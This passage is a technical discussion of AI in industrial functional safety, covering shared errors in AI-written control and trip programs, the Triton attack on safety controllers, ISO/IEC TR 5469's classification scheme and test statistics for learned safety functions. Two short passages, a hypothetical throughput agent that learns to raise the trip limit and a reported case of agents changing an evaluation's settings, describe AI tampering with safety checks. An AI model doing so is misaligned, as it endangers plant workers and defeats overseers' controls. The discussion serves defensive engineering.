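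Human review of an AI-drafted hazard analysis may catch less than managers expect. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reviewers who start from an AI draft look mainly for the kinds of hazard it contains, spend most of their time checking what is there, and doubt their own findings if they are not in the draft. Managers may also shorten the review because the draft took only minutes. In Siddique's model, these four effects multiply. If each left a reviewer with 80 per cent of their ability to find missing hazards, about 41 per cent would remain.

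Siddique's model is theoretical and includes no measurements of safety teams. It draws on related evidence, including a field experiment in which 758 consultants did 19 percentage points worse with AI help on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The remedy takes little enough effort to try anyway. Engineers can complete their own analysis before asking the AI what they missed, or the engineers and the AI can work separately and a lead analyst can combine the results.

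### AI-written control and safety programs

Suppose one model writes both the vessel's control program and its trip logic. The two pressure transmitters measure from 0 to 25 bar, but the model assumes 0 to 20. Both programs then read four fifths of the true pressure:

| Setting in the program | Pressure at which it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Controller holds 10 bar | 12.5 bar |
| Alarm at 12 bar | 15 bar |
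| SIF trips at 14 bar | 17.5 bar |

The mistake moves normal operation closer to danger and delays both the alarm and the trip. Only the relief valve still opens at 16 bar. The effect would be the same even if the transmitters, logic solvers and valves were completely separate and came from different manufacturers. If the model also wrote the software tests with the same assumption, both programs would pass them.

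*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI-written programs for programmable controllers on 100 simulated factory tasks, reports a similar shared mistake. In one case an AI workflow wrote a program to hand over a workpiece and the formal checks for that program. Both required the receiving device to confirm receipt before the gripper let go, but in the simulated plant the gripper had to let go first. The program therefore passed its checks but could never finish the task.

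The programs handled simple tasks much better than complicated ones. GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases and 25 per cent of the hard ones, where several jobs shared equipment. Of the hard motion-control cases that ran, 65 per cent broke a safety constraint. A typical trip compares one reading with one limit, so it is closer to the easy tasks, but a shutdown sequence with many valves is not.

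*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with reference programs after every scan, the short cycle in which a controller reads its inputs and updates its outputs. Across eight models and four methods of generating code, 84 per cent of attempts produced a program that compiled, but only 72 per cent produced one that behaved correctly. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 programs with faulty behaviour.

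Chen and colleagues then had each model write tests in one session and several candidate programs in another, and used the tests to choose a program. This raised the share of correct programs from 75 to 83 per cent. They point out that a misunderstanding can still appear in both the tests and the program, because the same model wrote both from the same specification. A stronger model would make such mistakes less often, but each one could still end up in both systems.

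Formal verification can cover far more situations than testing. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes an open-source tool that can prove a property of a controller program for every possible sequence of inputs, for example that the shutdown signal is present whenever the reading is above 14 bar. However, the tool must first translate the program into another form, and *K-ESBMC* (2026) points out that this translation step is itself unverified code. Even a correct proof would miss the vessel's range error, because the program does trip when its own reading passes 14 bar.

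A physical test would find the error, because a technician who applied 14 bar to the SIS transmitter would see the logic solver read 11.2 and fail to trip. Having separate teams for the two systems would also help, provided they do not work from the same model's draft. If the plant uses AI for one of the systems, the simplest choice is to use it for the control program and have engineers write the short trip logic themselves.

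### Why deliberate failures are different

An attacker can make control and protection fail together, so multiplying the demand rate by the PFD no longer gives the accident frequency. Someone with access to both systems could disable the SIF and then open the feed valve, or wait for an ordinary upset.

Accidental failures cause about 0.0005 accidents a year at the vessel. If a successful attack on both systems happened once in 1,000 years, it would add 0.001 accidents a year, twice as many as all the accidental failures. Upgrading the SIF from SIL 2 to SIL 3 would not reduce the number of accidents caused by attacks. Any estimate of how often attacks succeed is much less reliable than a valve's failure rate, because attackers adapt to the defences.

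Safety networks traditionally add a checksum to each message, a number calculated from its contents, so that the receiver can detect interference on the line. This works against noise, but an attacker can alter a message and calculate a new checksum that matches. In *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl tested the additional protection that a draft European machinery standard, prEN 50742, would require. On a wireless sensor link, cryptographic protection added only about 0.4 milliseconds, but it made the messages longer, so each radio channel could serve two safety devices instead of four.

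An AI system pursuing a single goal can also cause both the demand and the failure of the SIF, without anyone intending harm. Suppose the plant trains an agent to maximise throughput, every trip lowers its score, and the agent can change both the feed valve and the trip limit. Training will favour raising the limit and then the pressure.

Whether a learned system can weaken the safety function from outside depends on what the system can access. A pressure controller whose only output is a valve position cannot change the trip limit, however capable the model is, but an agent that can run commands on plant computers might. According to OpenAI, AI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers in July 2026 and changed the settings of an evaluation. The case supports keeping such agents away from safety settings, but it did not involve an industrial plant and gives no estimate of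 how often an agent would change those settings.

### The Triton intrusion

In June and August 2017, intruders used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The malware was meant to give the intruders complete control of the SIS, so that the SIS might not act when the plant became unsafe.

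The malware contained errors, and several safety controllers detected that something was wrong and put the plant into a safe state. The plant lost production but was not physically damaged. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's usual support for its safety system did not at first recognise an attack. Security specialists found the intruders only after repeated failures, when the intruders had already been in the company's networks for more than a year.

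The SIS had its own controllers, but the plant had not properly separated the safety network from its other networks. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* adds that the key switch on the safety controller was in the "program" position, which allows changes to the safety program.

Because the controllers fail to a safe state, the faulty attack caused a shutdown. This behaviour would have given much less protection against malware that worked, because the SIS could have appeared healthy until the next demand. People carried out this attack without AI, but an AI agent with the same access would have had the same opportunity.

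### What access restrictions can prevent

After Triton, the FBI advised plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and to send SIS data out only through one-way gateways. It also recommended locking the controllers in cabinets, keeping track of the keys, and sounding an alarm whenever a key switch is in the "program" position.

Another approach is to divide the plant's networks into zones, as the industrial security standards IEC 62443 provide. Each zone groups equipment with similar security needs, and a firewall or other device controls what passes between zones. For the vessel, these measures compare as follows:

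| Measure | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data link out of the SIS | Commands to the logic solver over that link | Changes through another connection or from the engineering workstation |
| Key switch in the "run" position | Loading a new safety program | Errors in the approved program, or bypass requests that it accepts |
| Hardwired trip or relief valve | Changes over a network | A wrong setting, a plugged connection or a relief valve that is too small |
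| IEC 62443 zones | Traffic that the boundary rules forbid | Misuse of a permitted connection or a stolen password |

One-way links also block resets and bypass requests from the ordinary control screens, so the plant needs a separate panel with wired switches. This is less convenient, but no software outside the SIS can set a bypass.

Hardwired devices give the broadest protection against attack. Jeffries and colleagues recommend relief valves and dikes as further layers, and note that safety logic built from relays is less exposed to cyberattack. On the vessel, a pressure switch wired directly to the shutdown valve's power supply would still work if an intruder took over both controllers. The switch would also need its own connection to the vessel.

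None of the four measures reduces the number of demands, improves an operator's judgement or corrects a mistake in the hazard study. AI programming assistants also make the restrictions harder to maintain. The FBI advises plants never to connect the safety engineering workstation to any network except the safety network, but many assistants run in the cloud, so an engineer who wants to use one has to write the program on another computer and transfer it on a drive. The FBI recommends scanning such drives first. A scan can find known malware but will not detect a programming error such as a trip limit of 41 bar instead of 14.

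## How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI used in or near a safety function

A learned pressure controller, an AI maintenance agent and a language model that writes trip logic can affect a safety function in different ways. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, classifies such uses by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes the AI's role in relation to the safety function, and the technology class describes how far engineers can assure the AI with known methods.

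### Authors, status and scope

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, wrote TR 5469. The subcommittee worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508, according to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on the draft.

Although TR 5469 contains no requirements, it may still have some influence on a dispute. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outsiders treat even informative IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

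TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, covers three cases:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that shuts off a burner's fuel when the flame goes out.
- Conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, such as the 14-bar trip on a vessel with a learned pressure controller.
- AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, such as a language model that writes the trip logic.

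IEC 61508 ranks three ways of reducing risk: inherently safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 covers only protective devices, and the German standards body DIN (2025) gives the same limit when describing its own edition. A model that chose the thickness of the vessel's walls or wrote the operating manual would be out of scope. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the proposal for a follow-on document, keeps the same three cases but adds requirements.

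### Usage levels

TR 5469 defines six usage levels. The examples here apply its definitions to process plants:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | Neural network that trips a burner |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically | Valve diagnostics that alert a technician |
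| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Language model that writes trip logic |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Language model that writes the program for an advisory display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Learned controller that changes the demand rate |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" | Model on an office computer that forecasts product sales |

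Read literally, the definitions distinguish B1 from B2 by what the finished function does, not by how much freedom the AI tool has. A language model that writes a whole trip program and one that only suggests improvements to it would both be at B1, although the first can do far more damage if nobody checks its work.

Level C also includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction, as long as the risk would stay acceptable if the AI failed. An AI early-warning system that prevents some trips would belong there if the plant could meet its risk target without it.

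### Technology classes and the classification table

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough on their own, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, engineers cannot use existing standards to develop and review the AI, and no known set of methods would achieve the necessary risk reduction.

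A table in TR 5469 combines the two scales. At level D the class makes no difference, and the concepts in existing standards are sufficient. At levels A1 to C the result depends on the class:

- Class I technology can follow existing standards.
- Class II technology needs an "appropriate set of requirements" for its usage level.
- Class III technology has no known solution as of January 2024.

The entry for class II uses the same words at every level from A1 to C. Under TR 5469, engineers are expected to work out the requirements from existing standards and from the report's own review of methods. The usage level indicates that the requirements for a network that trips a burner should differ from those for one that only changes the demand rate, but TR 5469 does not specify how or by how much.

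The table also limits learning during operation to level D. At levels A1 to C, a model may learn only offline, during development.

Another, less strict clause describes systems that adapt during operation as hard to validate and suggests considering them "very carefully" at levels A to C, which implies that someone might still use them there. Engineers who want a clear rule will need to use the table.

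Under the offline rule, a plant can still retrain a model and install the new version. TR 5469 treats that as a modification, with an impact analysis and renewed verification, and suggests planning in advance which events should trigger a modification. A fixed model can become less accurate if the process drifts away from the training data. For example, if a burner switches to a fuel with a paler flame, a flame detector trained on the old fuel may get worse even though its program hasn't changed.

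### Why one neural network can belong to several classes

TR 5469 separately classifies each element of a neural network system in a plant. These elements include the trained model, the software libraries that multiply large tables of numbers, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, and the processor that executes it.

A multiplication library has a clear specification, because anyone can calculate the correct product and compare it with the library's answer. Engineers can write and review such a library under IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, so it is class I. The trained model has no comparable specification for its parameters. TR 5469 describes deep learning models as more likely to be class II or III.

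The class I parts do not make the whole network safe. If a flame detector's network has learned to classify glowing furnace brick as flame, a library that runs the network correctly will reproduce that error every time.

Developers usually train models with general commercial or open-source tools, which are difficult to certify. The tool that converts the finished model into a program for the plant's computer is a better candidate for certification, and TR 5469 describes one such tool, TensorRT, as certified. The safety case still needs to cover both the training software and the software that runs the model, since a fault in the training software can cause errors in the model's parameters.

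A model's class also depends on how its parameters were set. It can be class I if engineers set them by hand, or if a learning algorithm found them and engineers then analysed and verified them. Large neural networks usually have too many parameters to verify this way, but engineers may be able to extract a rule from one. If they found that the flame detector relied mainly on how fast the light flickers, they could program a flicker test in ordinary code and leave the network out of the safety function.

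### Deriving acceptance criteria in three stages

TR 5469 proposes a "three-stage realization principle" for AI that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For the flame detector, this means collecting images of burners, training the network on them and running it on live images.

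At each stage, engineers start with desirable properties, such as robustness or verifiability. They break each property into topics and look for methods that address those topics. From the methods they derive acceptance criteria, which may include numerical limits. They must then make an overall argument connecting the criteria to a general principle of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

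TR 5469 works through parts of two examples. One is a warehouse robot that stops when something comes too close. A neural network estimates distances from camera images, and conventional software uses them to decide whether to stop the motor. For verifiability at the output stage, the developers have to define a correct output and the range of inputs to test. They then measure performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set. Before testing starts, they also have to decide when it will end, so that they cannot end it after a good run.

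The other example, a car's camera system, has a similar breakdown for its training data. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, pixel by pixel, and a third person marks a random 10 per cent. Disagreements can reveal unclear instructions before the network learns from the labels.

Both examples are at level A1, and TR 5469 puts them in class II because methods can be identified for every property. Neither example includes a pass mark. The robot's developers learn that they should measure errors per image, but not how many errors are too many. They would have to derive that figure from the reliability the safety function needs, which is the hardest part of the work.

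### Which IEC 61508-3 techniques still apply

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one and comments on their use for AI. Most entries say that the technique is applicable, but the difficult ones concern the trained model:

| Technique | Finding in Annex A |
|---|---|
| Black-box testing, process simulation, fault trees, configuration management, impact analysis | Applicable |
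| Tracing safety requirements through to the design | Applicable to general software; sometimes difficult for the model, because its requirements are hard to define |
| Suitable programming languages and coding standards | Applicable to libraries; very difficult for the model |
| Static analysis and structural test coverage | Applicable to libraries and to the code that describes the model, but less informative; adequate coverage of the inputs can be difficult |
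| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly for the whole application |
| Limits on module size | Number of parameters, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Stateless design, in which a program keeps little or no memory of earlier inputs | Not appropriate |

The annex uses pedestrian detection to illustrate the requirements problem. Engineers can trace the goal of detecting every pedestrian through the design documents, but they cannot list everything a pedestrian might look like, such as a person in a wheelchair.

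Structural coverage can be measured for a neural network, but the result means little. In conventional trip logic, full branch coverage requires tests to exercise both the "trip" and the "do not trip" path. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of multiplications for every input, so testing it on a single image of a flame could give code coverage close to 100 per cent.

The entry on stateless design is puzzling because the annex gives no reason for it, and a fixed network that processes each image separately keeps no memory between images. The annex also marks the IEC 61508-3 entry on AI fault correction as under review.

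An introductory note limits Annex A to class I elements. The annex's long list of applicable techniques is therefore not evidence that a class II model can meet the standard, even though several entries discuss trained models.

### Six uses of AI under the scheme

To classify a use, engineers can first ask whether the AI works inside the safety function, which leads to level A, or only helps to develop it, which leads to level B. If neither applies, they ask whether it can affect the function at all, which separates C from D. They then assign a class to each element. For six uses in a process plant, the definitions lead to these results:

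| Use of AI | Usage level | Technology class |
|---|---|---|
| Learned setpoint optimiser with a fully separate SIS | C, possibly D with strict limits | II or III |
| The same optimiser, also reading the SIS transmitter | C | II or III |
| Neural flame detector that trips a burner | A1 | II or III |
| AI diagnostics inside an SIS | A2 | I, II or III, depending on the model |
| AI-written safety logic | B1 | II or III for the language model, arguably I for the verified program |
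| Linear model that engineers verified after fitting | A1 | I |

A setpoint optimiser chooses the pressure that the vessel's controller should hold. It is at level C because it has no part in the high-pressure trip but can change the demand rate. If the optimiser is a class III neural network, the table lists no known solution. IEC 61511 is more permissive, since it accepts an unqualified controller of any design if the SIS is independent.

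If the optimiser also reads the SIS transmitter, a frozen reading could both disable the trip and make the optimiser keep raising the target. On the earlier figures for a shared transmitter, the accident rate would rise from about one in 2,000 years to one in 200. The usage level would still be C, so it does not reflect this tenfold increase. The analysis of shared devices in IEC 61511 is more useful here.

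The neural flame detector's output alone determines whether the fuel is cut off, so it is at level A1. Its dangerous error is to report a flame when there is none, because unburnt fuel can then collect and explode. Engineers could argue for class II by working through the detector's properties as TR 5469 does for the warehouse robot. Existing standards still cover the fuel valve and the conventional logic behind the detector. The required SIL also stays the same, because TR 5469 treats the necessary level of safety as independent of whether a function uses AI.

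A diagnostic model inside the SIS might look for signs that the shutdown valve is starting to stick and alert a technician. It is at level A2 because it takes no protective action. According to a note in TR 5469, however, the evaluation can change if safety depends heavily on the diagnosis. Suppose the SIF has 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour and the engineers assume that the model finds 60 per cent of them promptly. With yearly proof tests, the remaining failures give a risk reduction factor of 228. If the model finds only 20 per cent, the factor is 114. If the model could also close the valve when it found a fault, it would move to A1.

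AI-written safety logic falls under usage level B1 because the language model is used only during development and the finished program trips the process automatically. Its class depends on whether engineers classify the model or the program it writes. A large language model is hardly class I, but its output is an ordinary program that people can read, test and verify under IEC 61508-3. TR 5469 accepts learned parameters as class I once engineers have verified them, and the same reasoning could apply to a verified program, provided someone has reviewed it independently of the model.

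For the linear model, suppose the vessel's trip limit has to fall as its steel wall heats up and weakens. Engineers fit a straight line to test data, which puts the limit at 14 bar at 50 °C and lowers it by 0.01 bar per further degree, to 13 bar at 150 °C. The model has two numbers, and the engineers can check both against published data on the steel. The model belongs in class I even though it works inside the safety function at level A1. The engineers can therefore assure it more easily than a neural optimiser at level C.

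### Where level C ends and level D begins

The border between levels C and D is important because at level D the technology class no longer matters and the model may learn during operation. A hydrogen refuelling system for ships shows how uncertain that border is.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system that warns operators when leaking hydrogen is building up. Neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A second model forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates the uncertainty of its forecast. Operators can act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit of 4 per cent, at which a conventional emergency shutdown triggers automatically.

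Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D. They argue that the shutdown system has its own conventional logic solver and works whatever the AI does. A fault in the software that monitors the AI might cause unnecessary action, but it could not prevent the shutdown.

The forecast fits the definition of level C better. It is meant to let operators prevent shutdowns, which lowers the demand rate, and TR 5469 lists both increases and decreases in the demand rate as examples of level C. The forecast also adds risk reduction without being essential, which matches the note on level C almost exactly.

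The AI and the shutdown system can also use the same sensors. If those sensors read low, the operators get no early warning and the shutdown does not trigger. The early warning adds no protection against this failure, although the AI did not cause it. A wrong forecast could also persuade an operator to delay a manual shutdown. In tests on data from a 5.8-metre channel, the average forecast error was about 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen, which is large compared with a limit of 4 per cent.

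TR 5469 does not settle which usage level applies. It gives "Usage Level C or D" for a similar aid, a simulation that shows a human supervisor the likely outcomes of different decisions.

### What counts as sufficient segregation

TR 5469 does not define "sufficient segregation" or give a test for it. Its one example is a sandbox or hypervisor, software that keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. Such a barrier can stop a learned model from overwriting the trip limit or slowing down the logic solver. Neither the barrier nor a separate computer in another building limits how the model affects the pressure in the vessel.

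The definition of level D also requires behaviour control, which could cover the effects that pass through the process. For the setpoint optimiser, a conventional program could keep the target between 9 and 10.5 bar. The engineers would then calculate the demand rate assuming the target was always at the worst value in that range, and choose the SIL accordingly. They would also check that sudden jumps within the range could not make the pressure rise faster than the SIF can handle. If the risk was acceptable under those assumptions, the optimiser's choices within the range would not change that result, and level D would be defensible.

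A learned controller that moves the feed valve directly would rarely pass such a test. At worst, it would hold the valve wide open, placing a demand on the SIF every time the plant restarted. Most such controllers therefore belong at level C, however well the plant separates the hardware.

Level D would be of little use to plants if its definition, which allows no effect on the demand rate, were read strictly. That reading would exclude almost everything that influences a running process, including the restricted optimiser, which still has some effect on the demand rate.

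### Who decides between classes II and III

TR 5469 does not assign this decision to anyone. In practice the developer will probably propose a class and the functional safety assessor will accept or reject it. They may well disagree, because the class depends on whether suitable methods exist, and the developer has an interest in finding that they do.

The examples in TR 5469 set a low threshold for class II. TR 5469 puts the robot's distance network in class II because it can name methods for each property, but it doesn't show that these methods reduce errors enough. A developer could fill in a similar table for almost any network. The definition of class II is stricter because it requires the methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. An assessor should therefore ask for test results as well as a list of methods.

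A model's class can also change while the model stays the same. A new verification method could move a flame detector from class III to class II. The same network might be class II in a function that needs SIL 1 and class III in one that needs SIL 3, because the available methods can support the weaker claim but not the stronger one. TR 5469 notes that these methods vary in effectiveness with the application and the usage level, so class and usage level are less independent than they appear in the table.

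TR 5469 is also inconsistent about class III. Its table offers no solution for that class at levels A1 to C, but its clause on statistical evaluation suggests using test statistics to help justify both class II and class III technology.

### Criticism of the scheme

Two specialists at the German Social Accident Insurance's research institute objected that the draft's usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. A neural detector on a small laboratory burner and one on a refinery furnace, for example, would both be at level A1. Their criticism appeared in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation.

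This objection is only partly convincing, because the SIL already reflects the danger, and combining it with the usage level gives a fuller assessment. But TR 5469 does not explain how to combine them. One annex grades its advice on data and robustness for low, middle and high requirements, without matching those grades to SILs.

The KAN article also objected that the technology classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, which hardly address AI. It suggested classifying technologies by their properties instead, such as the complexity that makes deep learning systems hard to evaluate. This criticism still applies to the published version, which includes a note calling such properties highly relevant to classification but does not name any in the definitions of the three classes. However, the definitions do avoid relying on a list of approved technologies, which would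 soon be out of date.

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control because it treats AI as a store of knowledge that a conventional algorithm consults, whereas in an adaptive controller the AI itself helps to issue the commands. His main example is a modified NASA F-15 fighter on which a neural network adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could still steer normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces.

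Part of this criticism no longer applies. Ladkin quotes a passage about an algorithm and a model, and complains that the document defines neither term. The published text describes an AI model and its parameters, and defines "AI model". The drafters do not appear to have replied publicly, so it is unclear whether they changed the wording in response to Ladkin.

Ladkin's conclusion that adaptive controllers lack adequate guidance still holds for process plants. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the vessel can change the demand rate, which puts it at level C, but the classification table allows learning during operation only at level D. To use such a controller within the scheme, the owner would have to limit its effect on the process enough to justify level D, or stop it from learning once it was in service.

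## How much evidence a learned safety function would need

Engineers justify the SIL of ordinary trip logic mainly by how they developed it. IEC 61508 does not require anyone to show that the software itself meets the safety function's reliability target. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find this odd. They think developers should routinely demonstrate such reliability to an assessor, but they know of very few cases where this has happened.

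Several of the methods that IEC 61508-3 recommends do not work on a trained model, such as a neural network that cuts off a burner's fuel when the flame goes out. If the network is in technology class II, its developers need other evidence. The most direct way to get it is to put the flame out many times and count how often the network fails to detect the loss.

Those misses are systematic failures, to which IEC 61511 assigns no statistical rate. But the images vary from one flame loss to the next, and engineers can measure how often the difficult ones occur. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model's probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. If the flame detector fails only when soot covers half its lens, which happens in one flame loss out of 200, its PFD is 0.005.

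### Counting failure-free demands

Suppose the network misses a fraction p of flame losses. Its chance of passing n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.01, the test must be long enough that a network with p = 0.01 would pass it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The network therefore needs 299 failure-free tests. The same calculation for the upper limit of each SIL band gives:

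| PFD to rule out | Band below it | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence | Years for 100 burners, one demand a year each (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 | 3 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 300 |

Ladkin and Littlewood approximate the number of failure-free demands needed by dividing 3 by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for 95 per cent confidence, or 4.6 by the PFD for 99 per cent.

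These figures cover the network alone. If the rest of the SIF has a PFD of 0.0044, the network can miss at most 0.56 per cent of flame losses for the whole function to meet SIL 2. Showing that the network stays within this limit takes 534 tests.

A good network can also fail the test by bad luck. One that misses 1 flame loss in 200, half the failure rate that SIL 2 allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tests without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a true failure rate at half the limit and sets the number of tests according to two risks, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. For the flame detector, about 1,950 tests with up to 12 misses allowed would keep the 95 per cent confidence and raise the good network's chance of passing to roughly 80 per cent.

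### Real demands, test rigs and recorded data

A single burner that loses its flame once a year would take 299 years to provide enough evidence for SIL 2. A hundred burners with identical detectors would take three years, and conventional detectors would have to protect them in the meantime.

Testing on a rig is much faster. If technicians can light a burner, cut the flame and reset everything in ten minutes, the 299 tests for SIL 2 take about 50 hours and the 2,995 for SIL 3 take about three weeks of continuous running, so the number of tests is no great obstacle at either level. The harder problem is that every test uses the same burner, the same fuel and a clean lens, so the results don't show how the safety function performs under other conditions.

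Recorded data can cover more variety. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2 per cent of signs. To show with 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. A detector exactly at the limit would miss about 200.

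Simulation can supply any number of cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of TR 5469 recommends validating the simulator itself against physical tests. If the simulator cannot reproduce soot on a lens, even 30,000 simulated flame losses provide no evidence of how the safety function performs when the lens is sooty.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers railways, puts the usual accuracy target for AI models at 80 to 99 per cent, well below what is needed to meet the hazard rates that SILs require. It reports that neural networks are used in predictive maintenance of track equipment, but not at present in functions that need the higher SILs.

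However, reliability per demand differs from accuracy per image. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment accounts for two signs on an average flight and leads to a limit of two missed detections in 10,000. The system takes 12 images on each approach and confirms a sign once enough of them show it.

If recognising the sign in six of the 12 images is enough, a network that misses it in 10 per cent of images would miss about one sign in 20,000, provided its errors are independent. They probably aren't, since all 12 images show the same sign in the same light. If one sign in 1,000 were unrecognisable throughout the approach, the system would miss at least five times as many signs as its limit allows, even if it recognised all the others.

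### What the count assumes

The count of 299 is of little use unless the tests resemble operation. Suppose the flame detector misses 0.1 per cent of flame losses in clean conditions and 10 per cent in heavy dust. If heavy dust is present in 5 per cent of real flame losses, the PFD is about 0.006. If it is present in only 1 per cent of the test cases, the estimated PFD would be about 0.002.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the test records be identical to the distribution in the plant, because one unusual input can invalidate the estimate. Some software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, and in that mode it stops performing its safety function. If that combination never occurs in the test records but occasionally occurs in the plant, the resulting failures can't be predicted from the records. An influence that nobody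 has noticed can also invalidate the estimate. In one assessment, the developer was sure that the software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

A large operating record is not sufficient evidence on its own. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, over three times the number required for SIL 3 at 95 per cent confidence. They doubt anyone could show that the new application would receive the same inputs.

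Developers may include extra dangerous cases in a test set, as TR 5469 suggests for rare events with severe consequences. This is a good way to find faults, but the raw proportion of misses no longer equals the probability of failure on demand. To estimate that probability, engineers have to weight the miss rate for each kind of case by how often that kind occurs in the plant.

The tests must also be independent. A camera that films ten flame losses might produce 3,000 images, but images of the same event are so alike that all 3,000 may provide little more evidence than ten tests. Ten successes rule out only a PFD above 0.26. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious estimates for tests that may be correlated, based on the least confidence an assessor should have after a given number of runs.

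Protection functions have an advantage here over software that runs continuously. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) requires that one demand not affect the next. Software that returns to a fixed starting state after each trip often meets this requirement. A network that carries over information from earlier images would need a reset between tests and between demands in the plant.

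Testers also have to recognise every miss. If they label images with an older detector that overlooks half of the new network's errors, 299 apparent successes support a PFD no lower than 0.02. A miss can also go unrecorded when an operator closes the fuel valve before the network would have had to act, because the log may show a safe shutdown even though the network failed to detect that the flame was out.

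Finally, the test evidence applies only if the plant runs the same model that passed the tests and the plant itself has not changed since then.

### Drift and retraining

TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example because the season changes or a replacement sensor has a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the correct output for the same inputs changes. A protective device might stop a machine when a person comes within a set distance. If the plant later runs the machine faster, that distance is too short, even though the sensor readings look the same.

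Concept drift also affects conventional trips. If corrosion thins the example vessel's wall, a 14-bar limit may be too high. An engineer can correct that by changing one number, whereas a network needs new data and retraining.

Counting misses in service would reveal drift far too late. If a detector's PFD rose from 0.005 to 0.05, a burner with one flame loss a year would still go 20 years on average before the first miss. Plants therefore have to monitor the detector's inputs and act when those inputs no longer resemble the training data.

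The cautious response to an unfamiliar input is to trip, because a model's behaviour on such inputs typically cannot be verified, according to TR 5469. But false trips can be expensive. A monitor that checks one image a second and wrongly rejects one in a million would shut the burner down about every 12 days. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false trips, but it would also delay the trips that are needed.

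For slower changes, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that the owner should recertify the system or redefine where it may operate once its surroundings have drifted beyond those covered by the certification, even if the model itself has not changed. Any confirmed failure would become a compulsory test case in the next round. The rule is sensible, but it is a company's proposal for autonomous robots, with no results from use.

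Retraining is a modification, and it requires engineers to recheck more of the safety case than most software changes do. In a conventional program, engineers can often show that a correction to one function does not affect the others. TR 5469 points out that new training data for one risk can change how a model handles other risks. If engineers add images of dusty flames to the training data, they have to retest the detector on clean flames too.

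After retraining, the count of failure-free demands starts again from zero. Rerunning recorded tests takes little time, but if the engineers chose the new training data by studying the old test failures, the old test set is no longer independent. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A network exactly at the SIL 2 limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 tests. If a team trains 20 such networks with unrelated errors and tests each one, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

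### The limits of testing

Doubts about relying on tests are older than the present wave of machine learning. Ladkin and Littlewood name two 1993 papers as canonical, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini argued that the reliability required of critical software was often at or beyond the limit of what anyone could achieve, and even more often at or beyond the limit of what anyone could demonstrate.

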